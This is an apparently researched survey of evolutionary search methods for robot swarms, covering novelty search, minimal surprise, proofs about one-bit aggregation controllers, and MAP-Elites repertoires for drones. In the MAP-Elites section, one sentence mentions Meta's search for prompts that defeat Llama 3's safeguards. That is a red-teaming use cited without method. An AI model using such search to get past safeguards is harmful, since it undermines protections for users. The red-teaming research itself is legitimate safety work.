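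In the best solutions from fitness-based runs, the robots typically drove in large circles, stopped when they met, and abandoned a cluster after a while if it stayed small. Novelty search often found this solution too, along with others that used the walls. In one, the robots followed a wall for a while and then left it on a curve through the middle of the arena, where they eventually formed a loose cluster. In another, they drove straight to a wall, waited there or followed it, and stopped when they met.

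Robots that head for the walls usually end up far apart at first, so a controller that has evolved only this first half of the strategy gets a low fitness score and leaves few descendants. The robots were capable of using walls to gather, so the scoring rule explains why this behavior was absent from the fitness-based runs. Gomes and colleagues knew of no earlier report of evolved robots doing this, although cockroaches do.

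Novelty search has its own bias, which comes from the descriptor. Driving to a wall greatly changes the average distance from the center, so searches that used this distance as the descriptor produced many solutions involving walls. Searches that used the number of clusters produced more solutions in which robots followed one another. In one, pairs of robots met and one began to follow the other, until the whole swarm moved in single file. In a variant, the group stopped once it was large enough. Neither descriptor alone produced the full set of solutions.

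### Sharing a charging station

The second task was deceptive. Five robots shared one charging station, which held one robot at a time. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units per second with its motors off and 10 at full speed. A robot that never charged would last between 100 and 200 seconds, but the run lasted 250. The station supplied 100 units per second, enough for all five if they took turns.

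The fitness function was

F = 0.9 × (share of robots that survive) + 0.1 × (average energy)

with average energy measured as a fraction of capacity over all robots and the whole run. Gomes and colleagues added the energy term because of the bootstrap problem. Only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials, so survival alone would have given nearly every controller a score of zero.

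The energy term created a trap by rewarding robots for slowing down, which makes them less likely to find the charging station. If all five robots drive at full speed and never charge, their average energy over the run is 0.2 and the fitness is 0.02. If they stand still, the average is 0.4 and the fitness is 0.04. A second trap occurs at a fitness of about 0.22, when one robot finds the station and stays there while the other four run out of power. To improve on this, the first robot has to give up its place, and if the controller handles this badly, all five may run out of power.

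Fitness-based evolution came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs. In another 10, it never produced a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive, and the populations were stuck in one of two traps. Novelty search with a two-number descriptor consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive, and its scores were significantly higher. Among controllers with a fitness above 0.9, its simplest networks were also somewhat smaller, averaging 134 neurons and connections, compared with 146 for fitness-based evolution.

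Gomes and colleagues conclude that deception did not affect novelty search. However, the descriptor consists of the number of survivors and their average energy, which are almost the same quantities as in the fitness function. The search did not favor high values of either, but it counted a behavior as novel only if it differed from others in at least one of them. Much of the information about the task therefore came from the descriptor.

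The behaviors in this task also varied less than their descriptors did. The best solutions from both methods followed the same three patterns: after charging, a robot wandered off, circled the station or waited nearby. Novelty search covered more of the behavior space, but the extra variety came from versions of these patterns that looked alike to a person watching, such as robots going to charge at different energy levels. This is the reverse of conflation, and it means that a search can produce many distinct descriptors while finding fewer kinds of behavior.

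### Combining novelty with fitness

The four-number descriptor for this task, which adds speed and distance from the station, led novelty search to explore mostly swarms that ran out of power. Several variants of novelty search reintroduce fitness to reduce this exploration of novel but useless behavior.

In minimal-criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, a controller can reproduce only if it meets a fixed requirement. The researcher needs to know the task well to choose this requirement. If no controller in the population meets it, the search is effectively random. If it is too strict, most mutations violate it and waste evaluations. In the charging task, a natural requirement would be that at least one robot survives, but only about two of the 200 controllers in a first generation would meet it even once in ten trials.

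Gomes and colleagues' progressive version starts with no requirement and raises it gradually. In each generation, the program updates a fitness threshold c:

c_new = c_old + S × max(0, v − c_old)

where v is the median fitness of the current population and S controls how fast the threshold rises. A controller at or above the threshold keeps its novelty score, and one below it gets zero. With S = 0.25, the value they used, and a median that stays at 0.2, the threshold goes from 0 to 0.05, then to 0.0875, and so on toward 0.2. It never falls. The researcher can also use a percentile other than the median to make the requirement stricter or looser.

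The third variant, which Cuccu and Gomez proposed in 2011, is a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) × fitness + w × novelty

The program first rescales fitness and novelty to run from 0 to 1 within the current population. Gomes and colleagues set w, the weight on novelty, to 0.75. A controller with the highest novelty and the lowest fitness therefore scores 0.75, one with the highest fitness and the lowest novelty scores 0.25, and one halfway up both scales scores 0.5.

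In the charging task, the progressive version and the weighted sum both scored significantly higher than pure novelty search when all used the four-number descriptor, and about the same when all used the two-number descriptor. Both methods found the same broad range of behaviors as pure novelty search, but concentrated more on swarms with many survivors.

That shift helps someone who wants a working controller. A safety engineer may want the opposite, because a hazard analysis has to cover swarms that run out of power, jam or scatter. Adding fitness to the score means fewer samples of those behaviors, even if the search still reaches them. The engineer could instead use a fitness function that rewards failure, but then deception could affect that search too.

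### Rewarding predictability instead

Kaiser and Hamann (2020), in *Evolution of Diverse Swarm Behaviors with Minimal Surprise*, compared novelty search with another method that needs no task. In their minimal-surprise approach, every robot has one neural network that controls it and another that predicts its next sensor readings from the current readings and the chosen action. The two networks evolve as a pair, and their fitness is the average accuracy of the predictions over all sensors, robots and time steps. This score doesn't measure the shape of the swarm, but orderly structures tend to evolve because readings are easier to predict when the robots settle into a stable arrangement.

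The test swarm had 100 robots on a square grid whose opposite edges connect, so there were no walls. Each robot had 14 one-bit sensors for nearby cells and could move forward one cell or turn 90 degrees. Kaiser and Hamann ran novelty search with two descriptors. One was a single number, the robots' average distance from their center of mass at the end of the run. The other consisted of 14 numbers, the final reading of each sensor averaged over all the robots. Their baseline was a plain genetic algorithm whose fitness function rewarded aggregation.

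Each method had 50 runs, each lasting 100 generations of 50 controllers. A program then sorted the final arrangements into eight types, which fall into three broad groups. The approximate shares for two grid sizes were as follows.

| Method | Grid | Clusters and other groupings | Lines and pairs | Dispersed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 15 × 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Novelty search, distance | 15 × 15 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
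| Novelty search, sensors | 15 × 15 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Minimal surprise | 15 × 15 | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 20 × 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Novelty search, distance | 20 × 20 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Novelty search, sensors | 20 × 20 | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| Minimal surprise | 20 × 20 | 6% | 52% | 42% |

The descriptor again made a large difference. Novelty search using only distance from the center rarely produced lines or pairs, probably because this distance gives little information about how neighboring robots line up. With sensor readings, lines and pairs made up 12% to 18% of its results.

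Kaiser and Hamann also measured how evenly each method's results were spread over the eight types. Minimal surprise and novelty search with sensor readings were about equally diverse on the smaller grid, and the latter was somewhat more diverse on the larger one. Kaiser and Hamann judged the quality of a result by the share of robots that had joined the structure. Minimal surprise did significantly better on this measure than novelty search with sensor readings on both grids, and better than novelty search with the distance descriptor on the smaller one.

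These comparisons are uneven. For novelty search, Kaiser and Hamann counted all 250,000 controllers from the 50 runs, since any of them might be useful. For minimal surprise, they counted only the best controller from each run, 50 in all. They acknowledge that the larger number gives novelty search more chances to produce rare structures by accident. The classification was also lenient, so a swarm could count as an example of a structure even if only a few robots formed it. The quality comparison is biased toward minimal surprise, because it compares that method's best controllers with all of those from novelty search.

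Novelty search produces a variety of behaviors within a single run, while a run of minimal surprise tends to converge on one behavior, which differs between runs. Minimal surprise has no built-in pressure toward variety, so its results depend heavily on the environment. When Kaiser and Hamann varied the grid size, the most crowded grids produced only aggregation and loose groupings, the emptiest produced only pairs and random dispersion, and a 16 × 16 grid produced seven of the eight types. Minimal surprise also favors behavior that is easy to predict, so it is poorly suited to finding a swarm's erratic behaviors.

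The methods differed less in computing time than in how much checking they required afterward. On a laptop, a run took about 23 minutes with the genetic algorithm, 26.5 with novelty search and 55 with minimal surprise, which has a second network to compute. But someone who wants a particular behavior from novelty search has to look through every controller it produced.

### Recent changes to the algorithm

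Since 2025, researchers have changed which neighbors count toward the score and how separate searches share work. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) counts only neighbors with higher fitness. Each solution's score is its average distance in the behavior space to the k nearest solutions that are fitter than it. If no solution is fitter, the score is infinite and the solution always survives. A weak solution can survive only if it behaves differently from the better ones.

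The change turns novelty search into a quality-diversity method, which seeks many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) classes the original novelty search as only a forerunner of these methods because it ignores quality. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking robots and in a maze. The method beat MAP-Elites on most of the tasks, including those where obstacles or the robot's body made parts of the behavior space unreachable. It also doesn't require limits on the behavior space to be set in advance, which would suit swarms whose range of behavior is unknown. But it needs a fitness function, so it cannot replace plain novelty search where there is no task.

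Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, kept the original score and linked several related searches. Separate searches often rediscover the same solutions, so their program pushes the searches toward different regions of the controller space. It also copies controllers between searches, more often where earlier copies proved useful. The linked searches generally discovered more than separate ones in tests that included mazes and simulated robot control. Liu and colleagues did not test the method on swarms, but swarm researchers face similar duplication when they map the same robots in a walled arena and again in an open field.

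## Behaviors found in swarms with one-bit sensors

Brown and colleagues believed their study was the first to use novelty search purely for exploration, with no task to solve. They applied it to the one-bit robot that Gauci and colleagues had used for aggregation. The robot's sensor doesn't measure distance or count robots, so it reads 1 both for one robot 10 cm ahead and for a row of five robots a meter ahead. A controller without memory can use this bit only to choose between two pairs of wheel speeds, however long its program is. Such controllers are simple enough to work through by hand for one or two robots.

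### How turning on sight brings robots together

Suppose a robot runs the aggregation controller, (−0.7, −1, 1, −1), near a second robot that stands still.

1. The sensor reads 0, and the robot backs clockwise around a circle with a radius of 14.45 cm. A lap takes a little over 8 seconds. The center of the circle is always directly to the robot's left.
2. At some point on the lap, the line of sight touches one edge of the other robot and the reading changes to 1. The robot spins clockwise until the line of sight passes off the other edge. If the circle's center is 50 cm from the other robot, this takes a turn of about 9 degrees.
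3. Because the center is to the robot's left, a clockwise turn swings it forward, toward the robot in view. The reading returns to 0, and the robot backs around a new circle whose center is only 47.8 cm away.

Gauci and colleagues derived a formula for this step:

d′ = √(d² − 4Rr)

where d and d′ are the distances from the circle's center to the other robot before and after the turn, R is the radius of the circle and r is the radius of the other robot. For e-pucks, each lap reduces d² by about 214. The distance falls from 50 cm to 47.8, 45.5 and 43.1, and reaches 24.0 after nine laps. After the tenth it is 19.0, and the new circle passes within 1 cm of the other robot's edge. The moving robot's body extends 3.7 cm to either side of its path, so it backs into the other robot. The whole approach takes less than a minute and a half.

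The formula assumes that the robot reacts instantly. In the simulator, robots updated their wheel speeds only every 0.1 seconds, and a robot spinning at full speed turns 29 degrees in that time. It would therefore overshoot the 9-degree turn, which in this example brings the center even closer, to about 43 cm.

With different wheel speeds, robots with the same sensor can form a ring. Under the cyclic pursuit controller, (−0.7, 0.3, 1, 1), an e-puck turns left almost on the spot when it sees no other robot and drives straight ahead when it sees one. In a ring that revolves counterclockwise, each robot turns left until it sees the outer edge of the robot in front, then drives straight. The robot in front soon moves out of view to the left, and the follower turns again. These repeated small corrections bend its path into a circle.

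The size of the ring follows from the geometry. With N robots evenly spaced, the next robot is at an angle of π/N to the left of the direction of travel. The line of sight just touches that robot's outer edge if the ring's radius is

r / (2 sin²(π/N))

where r is again the radius of a robot. This gives a radius of about 15 robot diameters for 24 robots and 23 for 30. No robot measures the radius or knows N.

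### Searching for every behavior

Brown and colleagues simulated 30 of these robots in a square arena with frictionless walls. They represented each controller as a small neural network, with one input for the sensor and one output for each wheel, and evolved the networks with NEAT. Since the input has only two values, each network still defines four wheel speeds.

For each of the 100 controllers in each of the 100 generations, the program computed the five motion features and a novelty score based on the 15 nearest behaviors. It added every controller to the archive to record the full range of behavior. NEAT carries the most novel controllers into the next generation, so the final archive held 8,020 entries instead of 10,000.

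The 8,020 swarms were too many to watch individually, so Brown and colleagues grouped the entries and watched one example from each group. They first reduced the five features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a flat plot so that close neighbors stay close. The t-SNE plot separated the data into clear clusters, which plotting the original features two at a time had not done. They also found that clustering in all five dimensions tended to split single behaviors into several groups. However, t-SNE does not preserve long distances well, so a wide gap on the plot need not mean a large difference in behavior.

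They then compared two ways of dividing the plot into a chosen number of clusters, k. K-medoids picks k entries as centers, called medoids, and assigns every other entry to the nearest one, choosing medoids that keep these distances small overall. Each medoid is a real controller that a person can run and watch. Hierarchical single-link clustering starts with every entry in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest members until k remain.

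### How the clustering changed the taxonomy

Brown and colleagues tried every k from 2 to 10, watched the representative of each cluster and named its behavior. They counted clockwise and counterclockwise versions separately and included a "random" type, in which the robots circle individually without forming a pattern. The table shows how many different types appeared among the representatives for some values of k.

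| Number of clusters (k) | Types found by k-medoids | Types found by hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 |

Using more clusters did not always reveal more behaviors. Going from four clusters to five with k-medoids reduced the number of types found from four to three, because two of the types had two clusters each. With hierarchical clustering, eight of the ten clusters at k = 10 belonged to two types.

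K-medoids divides the plot into roughly equal regions, even where this splits visible groups, while hierarchical clustering picks out isolated islands. Many of the small islands were cyclic pursuit with a different radius or speed. Hierarchical clustering never found milling. Brown and colleagues prefer k-medoids for finding clearly distinct behaviors and hierarchical clustering for variations within one behavior.

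Neither method is well suited to finding rare behaviors. At k = 10, a person watches ten of the 8,020 controllers, each of which represents about 800 others on average. If a few dozen controllers made the robots jam in a corner, k-medoids would probably group them into a larger cluster with a harmless representative. Hierarchical clustering could isolate them only if they were far enough from everything else on the plot.

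Brown and colleagues acknowledge the "fundamental subjectivity" of the boundaries between behaviors. They also acknowledge that their method still required a person to inspect the results and adjust the number of clusters. They suggest that crowdsourcing or machine learning might separate behaviors better.

Another way to separate behaviors is to fix numerical definitions in advance. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of test for a milling circle as Vega and Nowzari, with a numerical threshold. The difference between the largest and smallest distances from the center must be less than 1% of the smallest. The looser circling that Brown and colleagues call milling would fail this test. Vega and colleagues also distinguish "diffusion", in which the robots spread out evenly, from other kinds of dispersal by requiring the distances between nearest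 neighbors to be almost equal. These definitions are repeatable, but they cover only behaviors that someone has already defined, and the researchers chose the thresholds by eye so that any observer would recognize the behavior.

### Two known behaviors and three new ones

Excluding the random type, Brown and colleagues found five behaviors. Gauci's group had already reported two of them, aggregation and cyclic pursuit, in robots with one-bit sensors. As far as Brown and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that such robots could produce dispersal, wall following or milling.

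Dispersal was the least surprising behavior, given that aggregation was possible. Milling, which ants and fish also do, was more surprising. A standard model of animal groups that produces milling assumes that each animal senses its neighbors' positions and velocities, whereas the one-bit robots sensed only whether another robot was straight ahead.

Brown and colleagues treat wall following and cyclic pursuit as separate behaviors, although wall following could be described as a circle too large for the arena. They argue that the set of possible behaviors always depends on the environment, and that in their arena the two have different movements and different features. According to the ring formula, 30 robots running the sample cyclic pursuit controller need a ring with a radius of about 23 robot diameters, which fits because the walls are 25 diameters from the middle of the arena. With two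 more robots, the ring would need a radius of 26 and would no longer fit. A list of behaviors therefore applies to a particular number of robots in a particular arena, and Brown and colleagues left the effect of changing either to future work.

The search also showed that these behaviors were possible but did not develop them further. Ozdemir (2020), in *Synthesis and Analysis of Minimalist Control Strategies for Swarm Robotic Systems*, evolved a one-bit controller to spread 25 robots evenly over a square room. The fitness function divided the room into 25 cells and rewarded the swarm for occupying as many as possible, as early as possible. Ozdemir ran the evolution 50 times, each for 500 generations of 12 controllers, and simulated each controller 20 times, for six million simulations in total. The best controller was approximately (0.72, 0.41, −1.00, −0.91). A robot running it drives forward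 in a tight circle while its view is clear and backs away quickly, on a much wider curve, when it sees another robot.

The sample dispersal controller of Mattson and Brown, (0.2, 0.7, −0.5, −0.1), follows the same plan, in which a robot circles forward until it sees another robot and then backs away. Novelty search can thus find the general form of a useful behavior, but tuning that behavior for a task takes a separate and much larger effort.

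Mattson and Brown later recovered all the known behaviors of one-sensor swarms using a different way of measuring behavior. This makes the list of five more credible but does not prove it complete. Proving that no one-bit controller can produce a behavior requires a mathematical argument, and researchers have developed such arguments furthest for aggregation.

### The record of the aggregation controller

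Gauci and colleagues tested their controller in 100 simulations with 100 robots each. Every swarm formed a single cluster, and the slowest took 663 seconds. Performance hardly changed when they cut the sensor's range to 30% of the greatest possible distance between two robots at the start. The controller also gathered the robots well despite sensor errors, even when the probability of missing a robot and the probability of seeing an imaginary one added up to almost 0.6.

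Three of the trials with real robots did not end in a single cluster. In two of them, 39 of the 40 robots had gathered. In the third, the robots were in groups of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes later.

Theory could not guarantee these successes. Gauci and colleagues had proved that with a limited-range sensor, no controller gathers the robots from every starting position, even if each robot starts within range of another. The e-pucks' sensors were reliable to about 1.5 m, and the arena was 4 m long.

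With unlimited range, the proof for two robots left open whether the controller always gathers larger groups and, if not, whether another controller does. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, 2021) showed that the controller can fail for any group of four or more. In the counterexample, the robots stand in back-to-back pairs, and each robot blocks its partner. If the number of robots is odd, one group of three stands back to back, facing outward at 120-degree intervals. No robot ever sees another, and none can move.

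In their diagram, the gap between neighboring pairs is half a robot's width. Gauci and colleagues count robots as one cluster if no other robot could fit between them, so by their definition these robots have already gathered. But the pairs can be any distance apart without seeing one another, and if the gaps are wide enough to fit another robot, the counterexample holds under either definition.

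### A geometric proof for every controller

Steinberg and Solovey answered the second question in January 2025. Their theorem covers infinitely many controllers, but the proof sorts them into 36 categories and uses a few basic arrangements to rule them all out. Each category combines one action for each of the sensor's two readings. A fixed pair of wheel speeds can make a robot do one of six things: stand still, spin on the spot, or drive forward or backward, either straight or along a curve.

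| Type of controller | Arrangement that never gathers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still on at least one reading | Every robot gets the reading that stops it. | 11 |
| Drives forward on seeing a robot | Pairs stand nose to nose and block each other. | 10 |
| Backs straight up on seeing a robot | Two robots face each other and back away forever. | 5 |
| Backs along a curve on seeing a robot | Each robot in a ring sees its neighbor and jams against the one behind, with a lone robot inside. | 5 |
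| Spins on seeing a robot | A jammed ring surrounds a lone robot, or the robots only ever spin. | 5 |

The first row covers controllers that would otherwise fall under one of the other rows. The last row includes the aggregation controller, whose robots stand in a closed ring facing outward. They detect nothing, so they push backward toward the middle and wedge against one another like the stones of an arch. The robot inside detects part of the ring wherever it turns, so it spins forever.

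Steinberg and Solovey proved that two robots always meet if each spins on the spot until it sees the other and then drives straight ahead. If both see each other, they drive forward and meet. If only one does, it approaches until it touches the other or comes into its view. If neither does, both keep turning until one sees the other. This controller fails with four robots if they start as two nose-to-nose pairs.

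The earlier two-robot proof is flawed because of how it defines success. Gauci and colleagues counted two moving robots as gathered once the centers of their circles were within 36.3 cm, the distance at which the robots can collide, but two robots on opposite sides of the same circle never collide. The proof for one moving and one stationary robot has a similar gap. If the stationary robot is at the center of the moving robot's circle, the moving robot never sees or hits it.

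Steinberg and Solovey also tried to repair the controller by slowing the left wheel from −0.7 to −0.18 when the view is clear. This shrinks the circle to a radius of 3.67 cm, slightly less than the robot's own radius, so two robots cannot share it. The repaired controller gathered two robots in all 10,000 simulations, but they have not proved that it always will.

### What a run of successes can establish

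The largest set of successful simulations consisted of 100 runs at each of ten swarm sizes, up to 1,000 robots. If 100 independent runs all succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%. This limit applies only to starting positions drawn the same way, here at random in a square with 1 m² of floor per robot. It does not apply to robots that an operator has lined up in a hangar, or that are packed tightly together after finishing another task.

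The theorem on random starts does not give a useful failure rate either. For the aggregation controller, Steinberg and Solovey described an arrangement in which pairs of robots back into each other and lock. The robots still lock if each one's coordinates are off by up to an eighth of its radius, about half a centimeter, and its heading by up to 22.5 degrees, so the probability of failure is above zero. But if four robots start at random in an area of 4 m², the chance that they land in this particular arrangement, within these tolerances, is less than one in 10²⁰. Many other arrangements also fail, so the true rate is higher, but nobody has calculated it.

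Whether such failures matter in practice depends partly on physics. Daymude and colleagues point out that e-pucks don't stay locked in back-to-back pairs, because small slips and collisions upset the balance of forces. In their simulations, small random pushes did little harm, but large ones often kept the robots from gathering within the five-minute limit. Sensor errors of up to 5% made gathering take longer, and at higher error rates nearly all runs reached the limit. Gauci and colleagues found what looks like far greater tolerance of sensor errors, but their simulations ran for 30 minutes.

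Even with noise, the robots can get stuck. Steinberg and Solovey simulated rings of 6 to 11 robots around a lone robot, using the repaired controller, and added errors in the starting positions, uneven wheels and slippage. Under every condition, the robots failed to gather in some runs, and failures generally became more common as the ring grew. Bouncier collisions made the problem worse, probably because the ring closed more evenly and trapped the robot inside sooner. Steinberg and Solovey counted a run as successful only if the robots almost touched. By the looser measure of Gauci and colleagues, a closed ring of up to 12 robots with one in the middle is a single cluster, but a larger ring fails by both measures.

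Engineers can also add randomness to the controller. Daymude and colleagues built a version of the aggregation rule for robots that move between points on a triangular grid. Without physical jostling, these robots often deadlocked, and they gathered fastest when about 22% of their sensor readings were wrong. Ozdemir studied the related problem of gathering on a square grid and proved that no deterministic memoryless controller solves it, but that controllers that choose their moves partly at random do.

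## MAP-Elites and repertoires of swarm controllers

Brown and colleagues had to sort their 8,020 controllers after the search ended, whereas MAP-Elites sorts controllers as it finds them. It divides the behavior space into cells in advance and keeps at most one controller per cell, the fittest found so far, called the cell's elite.

Mouret and Clune (2015) described MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, and it is now used well beyond robotics. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from LORIA, the French computing laboratory where Mouret works, lists two uses in AI: Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for new mathematical results, and Meta's search for prompts that defeat the safeguards of its Llama 3 language model.

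### The algorithm step by step

1. The researcher chooses a fitness function and a few features of behavior, which become the dimensions of the map.
2. The researcher divides the range of each dimension into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of empty cells.
3. The program simulates a batch of random controllers and places each in the cell that matches its behavior descriptor. If two land in the same cell, it keeps the fitter one.
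4. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the controller stored there.
5. It simulates a swarm with the new controller and computes the descriptor and the fitness.
6. If the matching cell is empty, the program stores the new controller. If the cell is occupied, the new controller replaces the old one only if its fitness is higher.
7. The program returns to step 4 until the computing budget runs out.

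Suppose the dimensions are scatter and rotation, each scaled from 0 to 1 and divided into thirds, which gives nine cells. Fitness is a score from 0 to 100 for saving energy. The map already holds a compact cluster with a fitness of 60 and a ring with a fitness of 40. The ring is in the cell for medium scatter and high rotation. The algorithm then evaluates three new candidates in turn.

| Candidate | Parent | Scatter | Rotation | Fitness | Matching cell | Result |
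|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning cluster | Cluster | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50 | Holds the cluster (60) | Discarded |
| Loose group | Cluster | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | Empty | Stored |
| Slower ring | Loose group | 0.6 | 0.7 | 55 | Holds the old ring (40) | Replaces the old ring |

The loose group is the least fit of the three, and a search for energy savings alone would have dropped it. MAP-Elites keeps it because nothing else behaves that way, and a better ring descends from it. Mouret and Clune saw the same thing when they evolved small neural networks. Most elites had a parent nearby on the map, but their longer lines of descent often passed through many distant regions.

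The borders between cells are arbitrary. Two rings with rotations of 0.66 and 0.68 fall on either side of a border, so both can be kept. Rings with rotations of 0.68 and 1 share a cell, so only one can be kept, even though they differ much more. The grid therefore conflates some behaviors in addition to any that the descriptor already conflates.

### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers usually judge a finished map by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cells that the search has filled. The quality-diversity score (QD-score) is the sum of the fitness values in all filled cells. In the example, the three candidates raise the coverage from 2/9 to 3/9 and the QD-score from 100 to 135, while the highest fitness on the map stays at 60.

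Maps with very different coverage and fitness can have the same QD-score. *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization* (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 25-cell map with 16 filled cells, whose fitness values run from 70 to 95 and add up to 1,359. A full map with a fitness of about 54 in every cell would have the same score. The survey therefore lists other measures to report alongside the QD-score, such as the share of stored solutions above a fitness threshold. In the example, 10 of the 16 solutions reach 85.

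Coverage has a different weakness, which is that its denominator can include cells that no controller could fill. Qin and colleagues divide by all the cells in the grid, as does *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), while Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that it is possible to fill. They point out that a cell can stay empty either because no controller produces that behavior or because the search missed one that does. The map looks the same in both cases, so a coverage of 20% of the grid could mean that the search found nearly all the possible behaviors or that it missed most of them.

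### How the map differs from a novelty archive

Unlike novelty search, which keeps its population of parents separate from its archive, MAP-Elites uses the archive as the population. Every stored controller has the same chance of becoming a parent, however crowded its part of the map is.

Mouret and Clune argue that this makes the search easier to predict. Under novelty search, a crowded region can become relatively novel again as other regions fill up, so the population may move back and forth between regions. MAP-Elites also needs less computation per controller, because it checks only one cell, while novelty search has to find the nearest neighbors among all the stored behaviors.

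In exchange, MAP-Elites requires the researcher to set limits for each dimension before knowing what the swarm can do, and to supply a fitness function even if there is no task. The finished map is also a less complete record than the archive of Brown and colleagues, who kept every controller, so anyone could go back and look for swarms that jam. If a MAP-Elites search finds two rings that belong in the same cell, one whose robots often collide and one that is more efficient, it keeps only the more efficient one.

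In their neural network experiment, Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites and three other methods 20 times each. The others were ordinary fitness-based evolution, random sampling, and Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition, a hybrid in which each solution competes on fitness only with its 15 nearest neighbors in the behavior space. MAP-Elites filled the most cells and found the best single solution. Random sampling came second on coverage, ahead of the hybrid. Mouret and Clune could not explain this result and wanted tests with more settings before relying on it, but it suggests that any claim of high coverage should include a comparison with random controllers.

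### A drone swarm with three jobs

The most detailed use of MAP-Elites on a swarm is the simulation study by Engebraaten and colleagues, in which a group of drones does three jobs at the same time. Each job has its own score:

- **Exploration.** The program divides the area into squares and takes the median number of visits per square.
- **Communication.** Drones within 200 m of each other can relay messages. The score is the area covered by the largest connected group.
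- **Locating a radio emitter.** The drones compare the signal strength they receive at different positions and repeatedly estimate where the emitter is. The score is the variance of these estimates, so lower is better.

The jobs conflict because exploring requires movement, whereas a network covers the most ground when the drones hold still at a fixed spacing. Engebraaten and colleagues therefore used the three scores as the dimensions of the map, so each cell represents one compromise among the jobs. An operator who needs more coverage and less exploration can pick a controller from a different cell.

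The fitness function, which had a smaller role, measured how gentle a controller was as f = 1/(‖t‖ + ‖k‖), where t and k are the lists of numbers that set how strongly a drone reacts to its surroundings. For each compromise, the map therefore keeps the controller likely to move the drones least and save the most battery power.

Each drone reacts to eight inputs: its six nearest neighbors, the adjacent square that the swarm has visited least, and the average of the estimated emitter positions. Each input draws the drone closer or drives it away with a strength of

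w(d) = k(2/(1 + e^(−(d−c)/σ)) − 1) − 2t(d − c)e^(−(d−c)²/σ²)

where d is the distance to the input and a positive value means attraction. The first term acts at long range, and the second acts mainly near the distance c. The number σ sets how gradual the change around c is. The drone's target velocity is the average of the eight pulls.

For example, with k = 2, t = −0.1, c = 500 m and σ = 100 m, a neighbor 600 m away attracts the drone with a strength of 8.3, and one 400 m away repels it equally strongly. The attraction and repulsion therefore move the drone toward a distance of 500 m from that neighbor. At 1,000 m, the attraction falls to 2.0.

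Eight inputs with four numbers each would make 32 numbers. One input, the least-visited square, provides a direction but no distance, so only one of its four numbers has any effect, which leaves 29. If each of these could take just ten values, there would be 10²⁹ possible controllers.

### What the search found

The map had 10,000 cells, with 10 intervals for exploration, 100 for communication and 10 for locating the emitter. Each run tested 40,000 candidates, in 200 rounds of 200. Each mutation changed one number by a random amount. In most experiments, Engebraaten and colleagues simulated each candidate five times and averaged the scores, so one run took 200,000 simulations and about 16 hours on a computing cluster.

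Over eight runs, the search filled an average of 2,031 cells, or 20.3%, with a standard deviation of 101, so it found a similar number of behaviors each time. It filled most of these cells during the first half of a run. Some of the remaining 80% may still be reachable, since eight runs of the same search may all miss the same behaviors.

Engebraaten and colleagues also removed one input at a time and repeated the search eight times for each input. The repertoire shrank significantly when the missing input was the nearest neighbor, the least-visited square or the emitter estimate. Without the nearest neighbor, only one of the eight repertoires contained any controller good at maintaining a network. These experiments test the capability model itself by showing which behaviors become rare when the robots lose a particular kind of information. The whole series took about 152,000 hours of processor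 time.

In earlier experiments, Engebraaten and colleagues measured exploration by the average number of visits per square, and evolution produced drones that shuttled between two squares. Using the median instead fixed this. The emitter score is still flawed because, in some special cases, the estimates agree closely with one another but are mostly in the wrong place.

### Switching between behaviors

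Engebraaten and colleagues tested whether an operator could change the swarm's behavior during a mission. They combined the eight repertoires and picked 16 controllers from the edges of the filled region. They simulated swarms that switched from one controller to another partway through a run, repeating each switch 1,000 times. Exploration dipped briefly while the drones rearranged themselves. After that, the swarm performed as well as one that had used the second controller from the start.

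These were averages over 1,000 runs, so a switch that broke up the network once in a few hundred attempts would barely change them. The test took place only in the simulator, although the limits on speed and acceleration came from earlier flights with real drones.

A controller can also switch between behaviors without an operator. Hasselmann and colleagues used novelty search to generate behavior modules for a larger controller that switches between them.

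### How re-evaluation shrank the repertoires

The same controller gets different scores in different simulations. To measure the effect, Engebraaten and colleagues evolved repertoires with one, five and ten simulations per candidate. They then simulated every stored controller another 20, 50 or 100 times and built a new map from the results.

| | Evolved with 1 simulation each | Evolved with 5 | Evolved with 10 |
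|---|---|---|---|
| Original repertoire | 2,937 | 1,957 | 1,841 |
| After 20 re-evaluations each | 823 (28.0%) | 857 (43.8%) | 859 (46.7%) |
| After 50 | 744 (25.3%) | 759 (38.8%) | 800 (43.4%) |
| After 100 | 700 (23.8%) | 724 (37.0%) | 743 (40.4%) |

The first repertoire seemed to cover 29% of the map, but coverage fell to 7% after 100 re-evaluations. The 2,237 controllers that were dropped still work. Engebraaten and colleagues believe that most of them moved to a different cell once their scores were more accurate, and each cell keeps only one controller.

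Running more simulations during the search mainly reduced the number of false entries. Evolving with ten simulations per candidate instead of one multiplied the total number of simulations by ten, but left only 43 more controllers (6%) after 100 re-evaluations. Even with ten simulations, about 60% of the original entries disappeared. The fine grid probably contributes to this, because with 100 intervals on the communication axis, a small error in the average can put a controller in the wrong cell.

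The re-evaluated maps probably understate what the swarm can do. As Engebraaten and colleagues point out, the search could not refill the cells that became empty. A repertoire evolved with 100 simulations per candidate from the start might well contain more than 743 controllers.
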